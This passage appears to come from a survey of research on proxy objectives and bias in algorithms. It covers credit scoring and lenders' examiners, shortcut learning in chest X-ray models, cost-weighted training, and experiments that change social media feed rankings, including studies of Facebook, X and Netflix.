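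Dobbie and colleagues' model of the examiners explains how such a bonus can produce bias without any prejudice. An examiner approves an applicant from group g if

$$b\,\beta_g\,L \ge t, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad L \ge \frac{t}{b\,\beta_g}$$

Here L is the applicant's expected long-run profit, b is the strength of the bonus, t is the examiner's cost of approving a loan, and β measures how closely early results follow long-run profit in the applicant's group. If t/b is £60, applicants in a group with a β of 0.3 need an expected profit of £200 to be approved, while those in a group with a β of 0.1 need £600. Short-run results might understate long-run profit for people with irregular incomes, who miss early payments more often but remain customers.

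The lender's records fit this account. Marginal applicants born in the UK brought an average long-run profit of £197, and marginal immigrant applicants brought £570 more. Marginal younger applicants brought £340, and marginal older applicants brought £348 more. Examiners were therefore holding immigrants and older people to a higher standard of profit. Profits from marginal women and men did not differ significantly.

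When Dobbie and colleagues compared marginal applicants on early default instead, they found no significant gap for any group. One would expect this from examiners who cared only about their bonus, but the estimates are imprecise. Older marginal applicants were 14 percentage points less likely to default than younger ones, but the margin of error was too wide to tell whether the difference was real. Prejudice is still an unlikely explanation, since most immigrants dealt with an examiner of their own background and the examiners tended to be older themselves.

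### A model trained on the lender's profit

Dobbie and colleagues proposed a machine-learning model as a remedy, and trained separate models to predict early default and long-run profit. Using the known outcomes of applicants approved by the most lenient fifth of examiners, they simulated refusing more of these applicants. The next most lenient fifth of examiners had refused a further 8.5% of all applicants. The table compares those examiners' results with what other ways of choosing the same number of refusals would have achieved.

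| How the lender chooses the extra refusals | Change in default rate | Change in profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners' judgement | −2.3 points | −£29 |
| Model using all characteristics | −4.8 points | +£38 |
| Model without nationality, age or gender | −3.9 points | +£33 |
| Credit score the lender already bought | −0.5 points | +£9 |

The examiners were fairly good at avoiding defaults, but their extra refusals cost the lender money. Refusing people at random would have been more profitable. Leaving nationality, age and gender out of the model reduced the gain only slightly, which matters because a lender may not be allowed to use them.

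Dobbie and colleagues estimate that, across all applicants, the model would have earned the lender £55 (21%) more per applicant than its examiners did, and £163 (61%) more for marginal decisions alone. These estimates are less certain than the figures in the table because they include people who never borrowed, whose profits the researchers had to fill in by assuming that the model predicted them perfectly. The lender did not use the model, so nobody has observed its effect on real decisions.

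Although people made the biased decisions in this study, it is useful evidence about which target to train a model on. The examiners' choices were similar to those of a rule that minimises early default, so a model trained on early default would probably have repeated their bias. A model trained on long-run profit would have approved more of the immigrants and older applicants whom the examiners undervalued, which would have helped the lender and made its decisions less biased.

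The model might not have helped the borrowers. Much of the profit came from top-ups and repeat loans, so the model would favour people likely to keep borrowing at very high rates. Some of them may have had good reasons to borrow, while others may have been unable to get out of debt. Dobbie and colleagues did not measure borrowers' welfare, and measuring a loan's effect on the borrower calls for randomised trials.

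### Scores that are less precise for some groups

A score can predict less accurately for some people than for others, even when there is agreement on what it should predict. Blattner and Nelson combined the credit files of 50 million Americans with property records and marketing data. They tested an earlier version of VantageScore on mortgage applicants, using the AUROC, the measure of accuracy in the sepsis studies. The AUROC was about 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and about 9% lower for people on low incomes.

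An imprecise score is not necessarily too low on average. It causes trouble because a lender that knows a score is unreliable gives it less weight and assumes the applicant is closer to average. If s is the applicant's score and m is the group's average, the lender's best estimate is

$$m + w(s - m), \qquad w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2}$$

where σ is the spread of true creditworthiness and ν is the spread of the random error, or noise. Blattner and Nelson estimate that ν is 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

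In an invented example, two groups both have an average score of 600. In one group ν is half of σ, so w is 0.8. In the other ν is 2.2 times as large, so w is about 0.45. For two applicants who both score 650, one from each group, the lender's estimates are 640 and 623. If the cut-off is 630, only the applicant from the group with the more precise scores gets the loan. The effect reverses for people with poor scores. Two applicants who score 550 get estimates of 560 and 577, so if the cut-off is 570, only the applicant from the group with noisier scores gets the loan. Noise therefore leads lenders to refuse some good borrowers and approve some bad ones.

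Blattner and Nelson tried to close the gap in accuracy between groups by training a separate model for each group and, in another test, by giving minority applicants more weight in the loss function. Neither change narrowed the gap much, even with machine-learning models that used hundreds of details from the credit files. About half of the gap came from differences in the files themselves, such as few loans, a short history or a past default.

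In a simulation of the mortgage market, making scores equally precise for every group cut the gap in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants went to people whom it would have been efficient to approve in the first place. The simulation left out changes in interest rates and did not specify how a lender would get the better data. Such data is hard to get partly because people whom lenders refuse have fewer chances to build a credit history, which makes their next score less precise too.

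This failure comes from inadequate information rather than the wrong target. A bank could have the right target and still reject too many good applicants from one group, so a gap in approvals is weak evidence that the target is wrong.

### The same score and different rates of delinquency

Bakker and colleagues found that scores were also systematically too high for disadvantaged groups, in that these groups fell behind on payments more often than others with the same score. Among people with a score of 650 in 2016, the share who fell at least 90 days behind over the next four years was 61% for Black people, 52% for Hispanic people, 47% for White people and 39% for Asian people. People from poor families also fell behind more often than people from rich families with the same score.

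But under another definition, the bias is in the opposite direction. Bakker and colleagues compared people with the same later repayment record and still found racial gaps in their earlier scores. Both can be true, as an invented example shows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 80 people, of whom 8 fall behind | 50 people, of whom 7 fall behind |
| Low score | 20 people, of whom 10 fall behind | 50 people, of whom 30 fall behind |

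People in group B fall behind more often than people in group A, both with a high score (14% against 10%) and with a low score (60% against 50%). Yet of the people who keep up with their payments, 88% in group A had a high score, compared with 68% in group B. A lender that wants accurate risk estimates will care about how often people fall behind at each score, while someone in group B who has always paid on time is more likely to object to the share of reliable payers with low scores.

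VantageScore's own study had found no bias at a given score, but it inferred race from the racial make-up of people's postcodes. When Bakker and colleagues used the same method on their data, most of the difference they had found disappeared. Their original figures use the race people reported in the census, which is more reliable. However, they counted delinquencies over four years, twice the period the score is meant to predict.

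These results complicate the case for adding information to credit files. Blattner and Nelson's simulation suggests that better data would narrow the gap in approvals. Bakker and colleagues estimate that if scores included all the predictive information that race carries, the gap between Black and White people's average scores would widen from 100 points to about 130. Both can be true because more data could make scores more precise and help reliable borrowers with thin files, while still lowering their group's average score. Mortgage applicants are also a select group, and Blattner and Nelson did not find that scores understated minority applicants' risk.

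### What better prediction does to groups

*Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compares traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on American mortgages. A more flexible model can affect groups differently because it finds real patterns that a simpler formula misses, or because it combines permitted inputs to infer a characteristic that the lender has excluded, such as race.

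Fuster and colleagues illustrate the effect of a more flexible model with a case where default risk rises along a curve. In an invented version of this case, borrowers have low, medium or high debt, and their true default rates are 2%, 4% and 10%. Half of the borrowers have medium debt, and a quarter are in each of the other groups. A traditional model that fits a straight line predicts rates of 1%, 5% and 9%. A flexible model predicts all three rates correctly, so switching to it lowers the predicted risk for borrowers with medium debt and raises it for those with low or high debt.

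Suppose two groups each have 100 borrowers. The first has 80 people in the middle and 10 at each end, while the second has 20 in the middle and 40 at each end. The traditional model predicts an average default rate of 5% for both groups. The flexible model predicts 4.4% for the first and 5.6% for the second, which is more varied. Neither model is given borrowers' group membership. The flexible model is more accurate for every borrower, but it rates most people in the varied group as riskier than the traditional model does.

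*Predictably Unequal* reports that Black and Hispanic borrowers in the mortgage data were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. When the researchers simulated how lenders would respond, differences in interest rates grew both between and within groups. But in a VoxEU column, they add that machine learning benefited disadvantaged groups in decisions about who gets a mortgage. One borrower might therefore get a loan they would have been refused under the old model, while another pays more than before, so whether the change is an improvement depends on how one weighs access against price.

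### Studies of models that lenders use

Few of these studies examine a model that a lender was using to make decisions, though the monitor's reports on Upstart are an exception. Fuster and colleagues trained their own models. Blattner and Nelson, and Bakker and colleagues, studied widely used commercial scores, but the scoring companies keep the formulas secret, and lenders combine the scores with other information and their own rules. Outsiders therefore have to infer a lender's full objective from its decisions. Dobbie and colleagues knew what their lender rewarded but could not publish the exact bonus formula.

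*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, also comes closer to lenders' practice by using the recommendations of government automated underwriting systems, which assess mortgage applications without knowing the applicant's race. Minority applicants were less likely than White applicants to get the systems' approval, and they tended to have lower credit scores and more debt. Recorded risk factors explained most of the racial gap in lenders' refusals, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points. Factors the researchers could not observe directly explained at least some of the rest.

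This is good evidence that unequal treatment of similar applicants played a limited role in recent refusals. But like the Apple Card investigation, the comparison takes the risk factors as given, including credit scores that may be less precise for minority applicants.

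## Laboratory tests of models that read medical images

Models that read medical images are easier to study than lenders' models, which outsiders can seldom retrain. Hospitals have released large collections of X-rays, so researchers can train a model on them, change one thing and measure the effect. They have used this method to examine shortcuts, labels that repeat doctors' oversights, and loss functions that weigh errors badly. They built most of these models for research, not for treating patients.

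### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept images from a hospital network in Indiana for testing. The labels came from radiologists' written reports. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the images from the other two sources. Most Mount Sinai images were bedside X-rays of patients too ill to go to the radiology department, and the hospital's labels also counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

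One network was trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC (how often it scored an ill patient above a healthy one) was 0.931 for new patients from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 for Mount Sinai patients alone, 0.733 for NIH patients alone and 0.815 for patients in Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, would have given an AUROC of 0.861 on the combined test.

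An invented example shows how this can happen. Half of 100 patients at one hospital have pneumonia, and none of 100 patients at another do. If every ill patient is paired with every healthy one, the healthy patient is at the second hospital in two-thirds of the pairs, so a model that recognises only the hospital ranks those pairs correctly. In the other pairs both patients are at the first hospital and get the same score, which counts as half right:

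$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.83$$

At a third hospital, the model gives everyone the same score and its AUROC falls to 0.5.

A neural network that Zech and colleagues trained to tell hospitals apart identified the correct one for over 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but it could also identify the hospital from most other parts of an image alone. Another network separated Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with their colours inverted. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves.

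To test whether the pneumonia networks used such differences, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and NIH | AUROC, new patients from both hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
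| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital was a better clue to the disease, the network did better on the usual test but no better on the Indiana images. Those images included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the decline in the last column is uncertain. But in every unequal group, the gap between the two columns is too large to be chance.

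Despite the shortcut, the original network scored at least as well in Indiana as networks trained on data from one hospital alone (0.725 and 0.756). The main problem was that the combined test overstated its accuracy. With the cut-off set to catch about 95% of pneumonia cases, the network correctly cleared 71% of patients without pneumonia in the combined test, but only 23% in Indiana. A hospital that relied on the 71% figure would have had far more false alarms than it expected. The screening was simulated, and the networks were not used in patient care.

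### COVID-19 models and marks outside the lungs

Early in the pandemic, many researchers trained models to detect COVID-19 using positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of lettering on the images, then perfectly predicted which images were positive.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The positive cases were 408 images from journal figures and websites, and the negative cases came from the NIH collection. The models did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Models trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the other images, even though the Spanish positive and negative cases came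 from the same region. Simpler networks had the same problem. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of variants and found that the choice of data mattered much more than network design.

The researchers then edited images to test which features affected the models' predictions. In one pair of images, from a healthy patient and an infected one, they swapped the markers that show the left or right side of the body. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the healthy patient and fell about 280-fold for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top edge raised the predicted odds about 700-fold, probably because infected patients' shoulders tended to appear higher in the frame. These are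 single examples, but maps of the regions that most influenced the models also frequently highlighted side markers and image edges, though the models did use the lungs to some extent.

### When a test at another hospital is not enough

A test at another hospital exposes a shortcut if the coincidence behind it does not hold there. Valencia's side markers did not indicate who had COVID-19 as the journal figures' markers did, so a model that relied on them made mistakes. A fall in accuracy can also have other causes, such as a different definition of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues tested that explanation by counting Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image, and accuracy still fell.

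But some shortcuts work at every hospital. If men are more likely than women to have the disease everywhere, a model that recognises a patient's sex will pass a test at any hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A model could learn to recognise the tube and score well in hospital after hospital, but miss new patients in the emergency department, who have no tube yet. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar fault, since one of its inputs was whether doctors had already prescribed antibiotics.

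Developers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used networks built to detect particular shortcuts. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative cases in COVIDx, a popular dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method detects only shortcuts that someone has thought to look for.

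These experiments used network designs from before 2021, so they are weak evidence about the newest imaging models. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) still treats shortcut learning as a general problem. It cites earlier studies in which the problem was not limited to COVID-19 or to particular designs, and more data did not necessarily help.

The COVID-19 models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors mostly relied on laboratory tests. At least one model, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research.

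Other imaging models sold to hospitals may do better. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* tested a commercial model on stored X-rays from 948 emergency patients with breathing difficulties. The model had an AUROC of 0.923, detected 95% of pneumonia cases and correctly ruled out pneumonia in 66% of the other patients. Laboratory experiments can therefore show that a common training method produces a fault, but not how many products have it. They also can't show how often a radiologist who looks at the same image would catch the error.

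### A knee model that learned from patients' pain

The test of the commercial model used two radiologists' readings as the correct answers, so a model that matched those readings, including any oversights, would have got a perfect score.

Radiologists commonly use the Kellgren–Lawrence grade to rate the severity of knee osteoarthritis on an X-ray. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Stanford HAI's *Better measuring stick* recounts that some people therefore suspected causes outside the knee, such as stress. Another possibility is that the grade misses painful damage.

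To test this, a team from Stanford, Harvard, the University of Chicago and Berkeley trained a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. The data came from a long-running study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, the team trained the network on data from 2,877 people and tested it on data from 1,295.

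If G is the average difference in pain between Black patients and others, and G′ is the difference that remains after adjusting for a measure of severity, the share that the measure explains is

$$\frac{G - G'}{G}$$

Adjusting for radiologists' grades reduced the racial difference in pain by 9%, while adjusting for the network's predictions reduced it by 43%. The ratio between these reductions is less certain, and could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 12. Results were similar for patients with low incomes or less education. The network also did better when trained on data that included these groups than when trained on an equally large but less diverse set.

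A network trained to predict the grade instead would have label choice bias, like the hospital risk model that predicted cost. The flawed measure here is a scale that doctors use in clinical practice, though the network actually built was a research model.

The result suggests that X-rays contain signs of painful damage that the grade leaves out. It does not identify that damage, because a neural network's score does not specify what is wrong. More than half of the racial difference remains unexplained. Pain may be a better target than the grade for deciding who needs treatment, but a patient's pain does not show whether an operation would relieve it.

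### Labels for early cancer

Patients can report pain, but early cancer may have no equivalent outcome to record. In 2019 the physicians Adewole Adamson and Gilbert Welch argued that pathologists' labels do not show which early cancers would cause harm. Pathologists judge how cells look under a microscope, and some growths that look like cancer would never have troubled the patient. A model trained on these labels learns to reproduce pathologists' judgements of how cells look.

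Suppose pathologists label 100 small growths as cancer, and 40 of them would eventually have made the patient ill. A model that flags all 100 matches the labels perfectly, but it cannot distinguish the 40 from the other 60. If a more sensitive model finds another 50 growths that pathologists also call cancer, of which 5 would have done harm, it scores better against the labels but leads doctors to treat 45 more people who did not need treatment.

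Doctors usually treat the cancers they find, so they never learn what would have happened without treatment, just as lenders never learn whether the applicants they refuse would have repaid. Adamson and Welch make an argument about labels and do not measure a particular model's failure, so this is not a documented mismatch. Screening trials are needed to determine whether finding more early cancers helps patients.

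### Training on the costs of error

Even with a good label, a model can be trained to give the wrong weight to different errors. Developers often try to fix this by weighting each error in the loss function by the harm it does. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found in *Misaligned by Design* that this can make a model worse, even when its errors are scored with those same weights.

In an invented example, a hospital considers a missed case of pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm. It compares three methods on 1,000 patients, 10 of whom have pneumonia.

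| Method | Missed cases | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with a 50% cut-off | 6 | 2 | 596 |
| Training with the 99-to-1 costs | 2 | 300 | 498 |
| Ordinary training, then adjusting for the costs | 1 | 250 | 349 |

Training with the costs is better than ignoring them, but adjusting afterwards is better still. If an ordinary model estimates the probability of pneumonia as q, the adjusted score is

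$$p = \frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}$$

This score exceeds one half whenever q is above 1%, so the adjustment amounts to lowering the cut-off, as in the earlier tumour example.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks. Learning means working out from the image how likely the disease is, and choosing means deciding what to do given that probability. The 99-to-1 weighting of errors is right for choosing, but putting it in the loss function also affects learning. Under that weighting, the best output for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia is 92%, and for a patient with a 90% chance it is 99.9%. These outputs are so close that the model gains little by learning to tell the two patients apart.

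For example, suppose a model gives every patient in a group a 50% chance of pneumonia, then learns to split them into two equal groups with chances of 30% and 70%. This reduces the ordinary loss for these patients by 12%, but the weighted loss by only 6%. If only missed cases count, the model can minimise its loss by calling everyone ill, without learning anything.

To test this, Autor and colleagues used 91,324 NIH chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or none. They weighted errors on one disease 99 times as heavily as errors on any other category, and trained five networks with each method. The table compares the networks by weighted loss (lower is better) and by the value of their final classifications.

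| Disease given extra weight | Loss, trained with the costs | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Gain in value of classifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 5.8% |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 2.3% |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0% |
| Infiltration (cloudy areas in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0% |

For pneumonia, the worst of the five adjusted networks had a lower loss than the best of those trained with the costs. The adjusted networks also had a lower average loss for the other three diseases, but they classified images better for only one of those diseases. A patient would notice only a change in classification, so the practical gain was often small or absent.

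The pneumonia result also depends on few patients. If the disease was as rare in the test images as in the training images, only about 55 test images showed it. The networks had to choose among many diseases. In earlier work on the simpler task of detecting whether pneumonia was present, some of the same researchers found effects too small to matter much in practice. The new study is a working paper without peer review, and its networks were for research only. The study used the same network design as the pneumonia and COVID-19 experiments, and all three relied partly on the NIH images, so a peculiarity of that collection could have affected all of them.

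The explanation is less certain than the measurements. Heavy weights also make training depend on a small number of images, which could reduce the model's accuracy for ordinary statistical reasons. Autor and colleagues reject one version of this explanation because, if it were right, ordinary training should do better even without the adjustment, and it did not. But unadjusted predictions are bound to do badly when misses count 99 times as much, so this comparison does not rule out a loss of statistical precision.

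Under either explanation, developers should compare the two methods before building the costs into training.

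## Experiments that change how feeds are ranked

Researchers have to try a new feed ranking on people to learn how it affects them, whereas they can retrain an imaging model on stored X-rays. Platforms routinely run such trials by giving the new ranking to a random group of users and comparing them with users who keep the old one. Outside researchers have run similar experiments, mostly to study politics. The measures used in these experiments include how much people use a feed, which is indirect evidence of what they want; what they think of it, which is more direct evidence; and how they feel about the opposing political party, which is a separate question.

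### Short tests and long tests

Platforms publish few results from their ranking experiments. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) collected the public evidence in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, for a workshop of platform staff and academics. They distinguish engagement from retention, meaning whether users keep coming back. A platform typically tests a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. It may also keep a holdout group of users on the old version to judge a team's work over six to twelve months.

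Tom Cunningham writes in *Ranking by engagement* (2023) that companies' leaders care most about retention and would give up a lot of engagement for it, but that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement.

People use feeds more when they are ranked by predicted engagement. Twitter has kept a group on a chronological feed since 2016, and a 2022 paper reported that its members saw about 38% fewer posts a day. When Facebook tested a partly chronological feed, time spent had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In a 2020 experiment with chronological feeds, time spent fell on average by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. These tests do not isolate the effect of optimising for engagement, because the ordinary feeds also used post-quality scores and the chronological ones usually kept some filters.

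In three other cases that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the early result pointed the wrong way.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by clicks and watch time, not clicks alone (2012) | Fewer clicks | Higher retention |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time recovered by three months and rose above the holdout group's |
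| Facebook drops some quality scores for a random group of users | Posts viewed up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |

The quality scores in the Facebook test included penalties for clickbait and for "ad farms", and removing those penalties had the largest effect. If Facebook had judged by the first month's activity, it would have dropped them for everyone. YouTube would have gone back to promoting tabloid videos if it had looked only at watch time in the third week.

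An invented example shows how a reversal can happen. A new ranking makes each user click 5% more, but every month it drives away an extra 1% of the users who remain. Compared with the old ranking, total clicks after n months are

$$1.05 \times 0.99^{\,n}$$

After two weeks the new ranking is more than 4% ahead. It falls behind in the fifth month, and after two years it is more than 17% behind. The two-week test measures the gain accurately, but almost none of the loss has happened by then.

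The figures in the table come from the companies or from leaked documents, and the size of Facebook's two-year decline is not given. Three cases show that short tests can mislead on large platforms, but no one outside the companies knows how often this happens, because people are more likely to report a striking reversal than a test that was right from the start.

Retention is also only a proxy for what users want. People who leave a feed were probably dissatisfied with it, but people who stay may do so from habit or because their friends are there. The 2012 change is good evidence that watch time predicted retention better than clicks did, but much weaker evidence that viewers were glad they had spent the time.

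### What users said in platforms' own tests

Platforms have also surveyed users during experiments. In 2018 Facebook compared users of its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a holdout group, and the number giving the highest satisfaction rating was 0.5% higher under the new ranking. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users of the new ranking and a group held out from it for six months.

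These results weaken the case that the 2018 formula made users unhappy with their feeds. But the holdout group saw posts by the same publishers and political parties as everyone else. If those publishers and parties had written angrier posts to suit the new formula, both groups would have seen them, and comparing the groups would not have revealed the effect.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes usually move broad measures such as well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Users' answers about particular posts are easier to shift. Facebook once ranked political content partly by whether it predicted users would say a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. In another test, it predicted which posts users would dislike, using signals such as clicks on the button that hides a post. Users' "worth your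 time" ratings rose by 3.3%, and the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8% to 10%.

The second test is some of the best platform evidence that a feed can improve in users' own judgment if its objective accounts for what they dislike. The gain was modest, and survey answers are hard to predict. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for the workshop participants' view that survey-based ranking improves retention.

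### Better recommendations at Netflix

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026), published by Netflix staff, describes a holdout experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the others got every improvement Netflix released during the test. The changes included new model designs, new input data and different weights on actions such as plays and "thumbs up" ratings. Netflix optimises such engagement signals as proxies for whether members will keep subscribing.

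Subscribers with the updated recommender watched 0.37% more hours and played 1.2% more distinct titles. Recommendations shifted from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones. Subscribers also completed 1.3% more titles and rated 0.57% more titles positively. Under even the strictest definition, a long film counted as completed if a subscriber watched 45 minutes of it on the first day.

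The average title was no better liked. Viewers completed a slightly smaller share of the titles they started, on the 30-minute definition, and rated a slightly smaller share positively. This can happen even when viewers gain. Suppose someone used to start ten titles and finish six, and now starts twelve and finishes seven. They liked one more title enough to finish it, but their completion rate has dropped from 60% to 58%. Aridor and colleagues found that people's later choices tended to suit them less well, which fits this explanation, but could not determine whether the new titles were better or worse matches than the ones they replaced.

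The experiment is a useful contrast to the social media cases, because Netflix improved its engagement-based recommender and viewers apparently found more that they liked. However, all the researchers worked for Netflix, and they did not ask subscribers whether the extra viewing was worthwhile. The result also may not apply to feeds, because Netflix's revenue depends on subscription renewals and its films can't rise in the rankings by provoking arguments in comments.

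### Turning the algorithm off and on

The largest experiments involving outside researchers have tested whether feed algorithms change people's politics. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to move a random sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual feed to a chronological one. The change reduced the time people spent on both platforms.

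People's feeds changed a great deal, with more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not detectably change. Other experiments with Meta removed reshared posts or showed users fewer posts from like-minded sources, and these had no detectable effect on attitudes either.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent experiment that tested switching between X's algorithmic and chronological feeds in both directions. In summer 2023, X users could choose either feed, and 76% of the participants were using the algorithmic one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main results cover 4,965 people, about 85% of whom said they had mostly or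 always used their assigned feed.

| Outcome | Chronological users: stayed / switched to algorithm | Algorithm users: stayed / switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% / 82.1% | 80.5% / 78.9% |
| Shared Republicans' policy priorities | 37.8% / 42.5% | 43.3% / 44.3% |
| Considered investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% / 25.2% | 23.4% / 22.4% |
| Had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | 33.4% / 40.9% | 41.0% / 40.2% |
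| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% / 11.7% | 9.8% / 10.0% |

Every difference in the middle column is larger than expected from chance, and none in the last column is. Sample size alone does not explain this contrast, because about three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one. Switching the algorithm on moved opinions 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Switching the algorithm on or off did not affect party loyalty, well-being or affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

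Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of the asymmetry. Suppose a user follows 50 accounts, none of them run by activists. The algorithm shows her posts by several activists, and she follows five of them. Those five stay in her feed if she returns to the chronological one. An experiment that begins at this point may find no effect, because both feeds contain the activists. An experiment that begins before she has used the algorithm compares a feed with activists to one without.

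Data from a browser extension support this account. After the experiment, the researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had started on that setting. The feeds of those who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic setting contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. Only 599 participants ran the extension at that stage, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

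The Meta and X results can therefore both be right. Guess and colleagues switched off an algorithm that participants had already been using, and Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on attitudes when they switched off X's. But the X result doesn't establish that Facebook's algorithm had changed anyone's views earlier, because X's algorithm promoted conservative posts in 2023 and Facebook's might have promoted something else. People who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed may also have responded differently because of their personalities. The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but personality was not among them. Both experiments, like Facebook's holdout test, also leave out how ranking changes what people write.

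Neither experiment is good evidence that the feed fails to give users what they value. Someone whose opinion of Zelensky changes after reading X may have got exactly the posts they wanted. The shift matters to anyone worried about a company's influence on public opinion, but it doesn't show whether users value their feed. The most relevant results on that question are the changes in use, which favour the algorithm, and the lack of an effect on well-being.

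### Feeds designed to reduce hostility

A chronological feed changes many things at once. Piccardi and colleagues, in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), tested the narrower idea that feeds polarise people by showing them particular kinds of post. Their browser extension, which did not need X's cooperation, used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, and moved them up or down the feed. According to Beckwith's summary for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, feelings towards the opposing party changed within days.

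People rated each party from 0 to 100 on a "feeling thermometer", and after ten days the effect was 2.1 degrees. This is good evidence that the order of posts can affect hostility, even though switching between whole feeds did not.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. They assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two favoured posts with qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one of them also ranked insults and outrage lower. The other three added news from varied sources, replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties, or showed posts that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.

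Across all five alternative rankings, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's ratings of the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. Participants felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The effect is tiny, but a platform could apply such a ranking to all its users and keep it in place. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so phones still showed the usual feeds, which may have diluted the effect.

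The alternative feeds made people's experiences on the platforms slightly worse, lowering an index of those experiences by 0.038 standard deviations. This was mainly due to added news, which lowered the index by 0.068, and posts that challenged stereotypes, which lowered it by 0.064. Stray and colleagues suggest that bad news is upsetting and that people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted. These feeds also replaced some posts from accounts that users had chosen to follow.

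Added news was also one of only two alternatives that individually reduced polarisation by a statistically significant amount. The other was the feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage, and it did not significantly worsen people's experiences. The trade-off between reducing polarisation and giving users a feed they like may therefore depend on the method. Where that trade-off exists, replacing engagement with a social goal creates a different mismatch, because researchers, not users, chose the goal.

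With the replacement feeds, people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. If X's own ranking had maximised time on the site, replacing it with any of these feeds should have reduced that time. X was therefore either optimising something else or optimising time on the site imperfectly.

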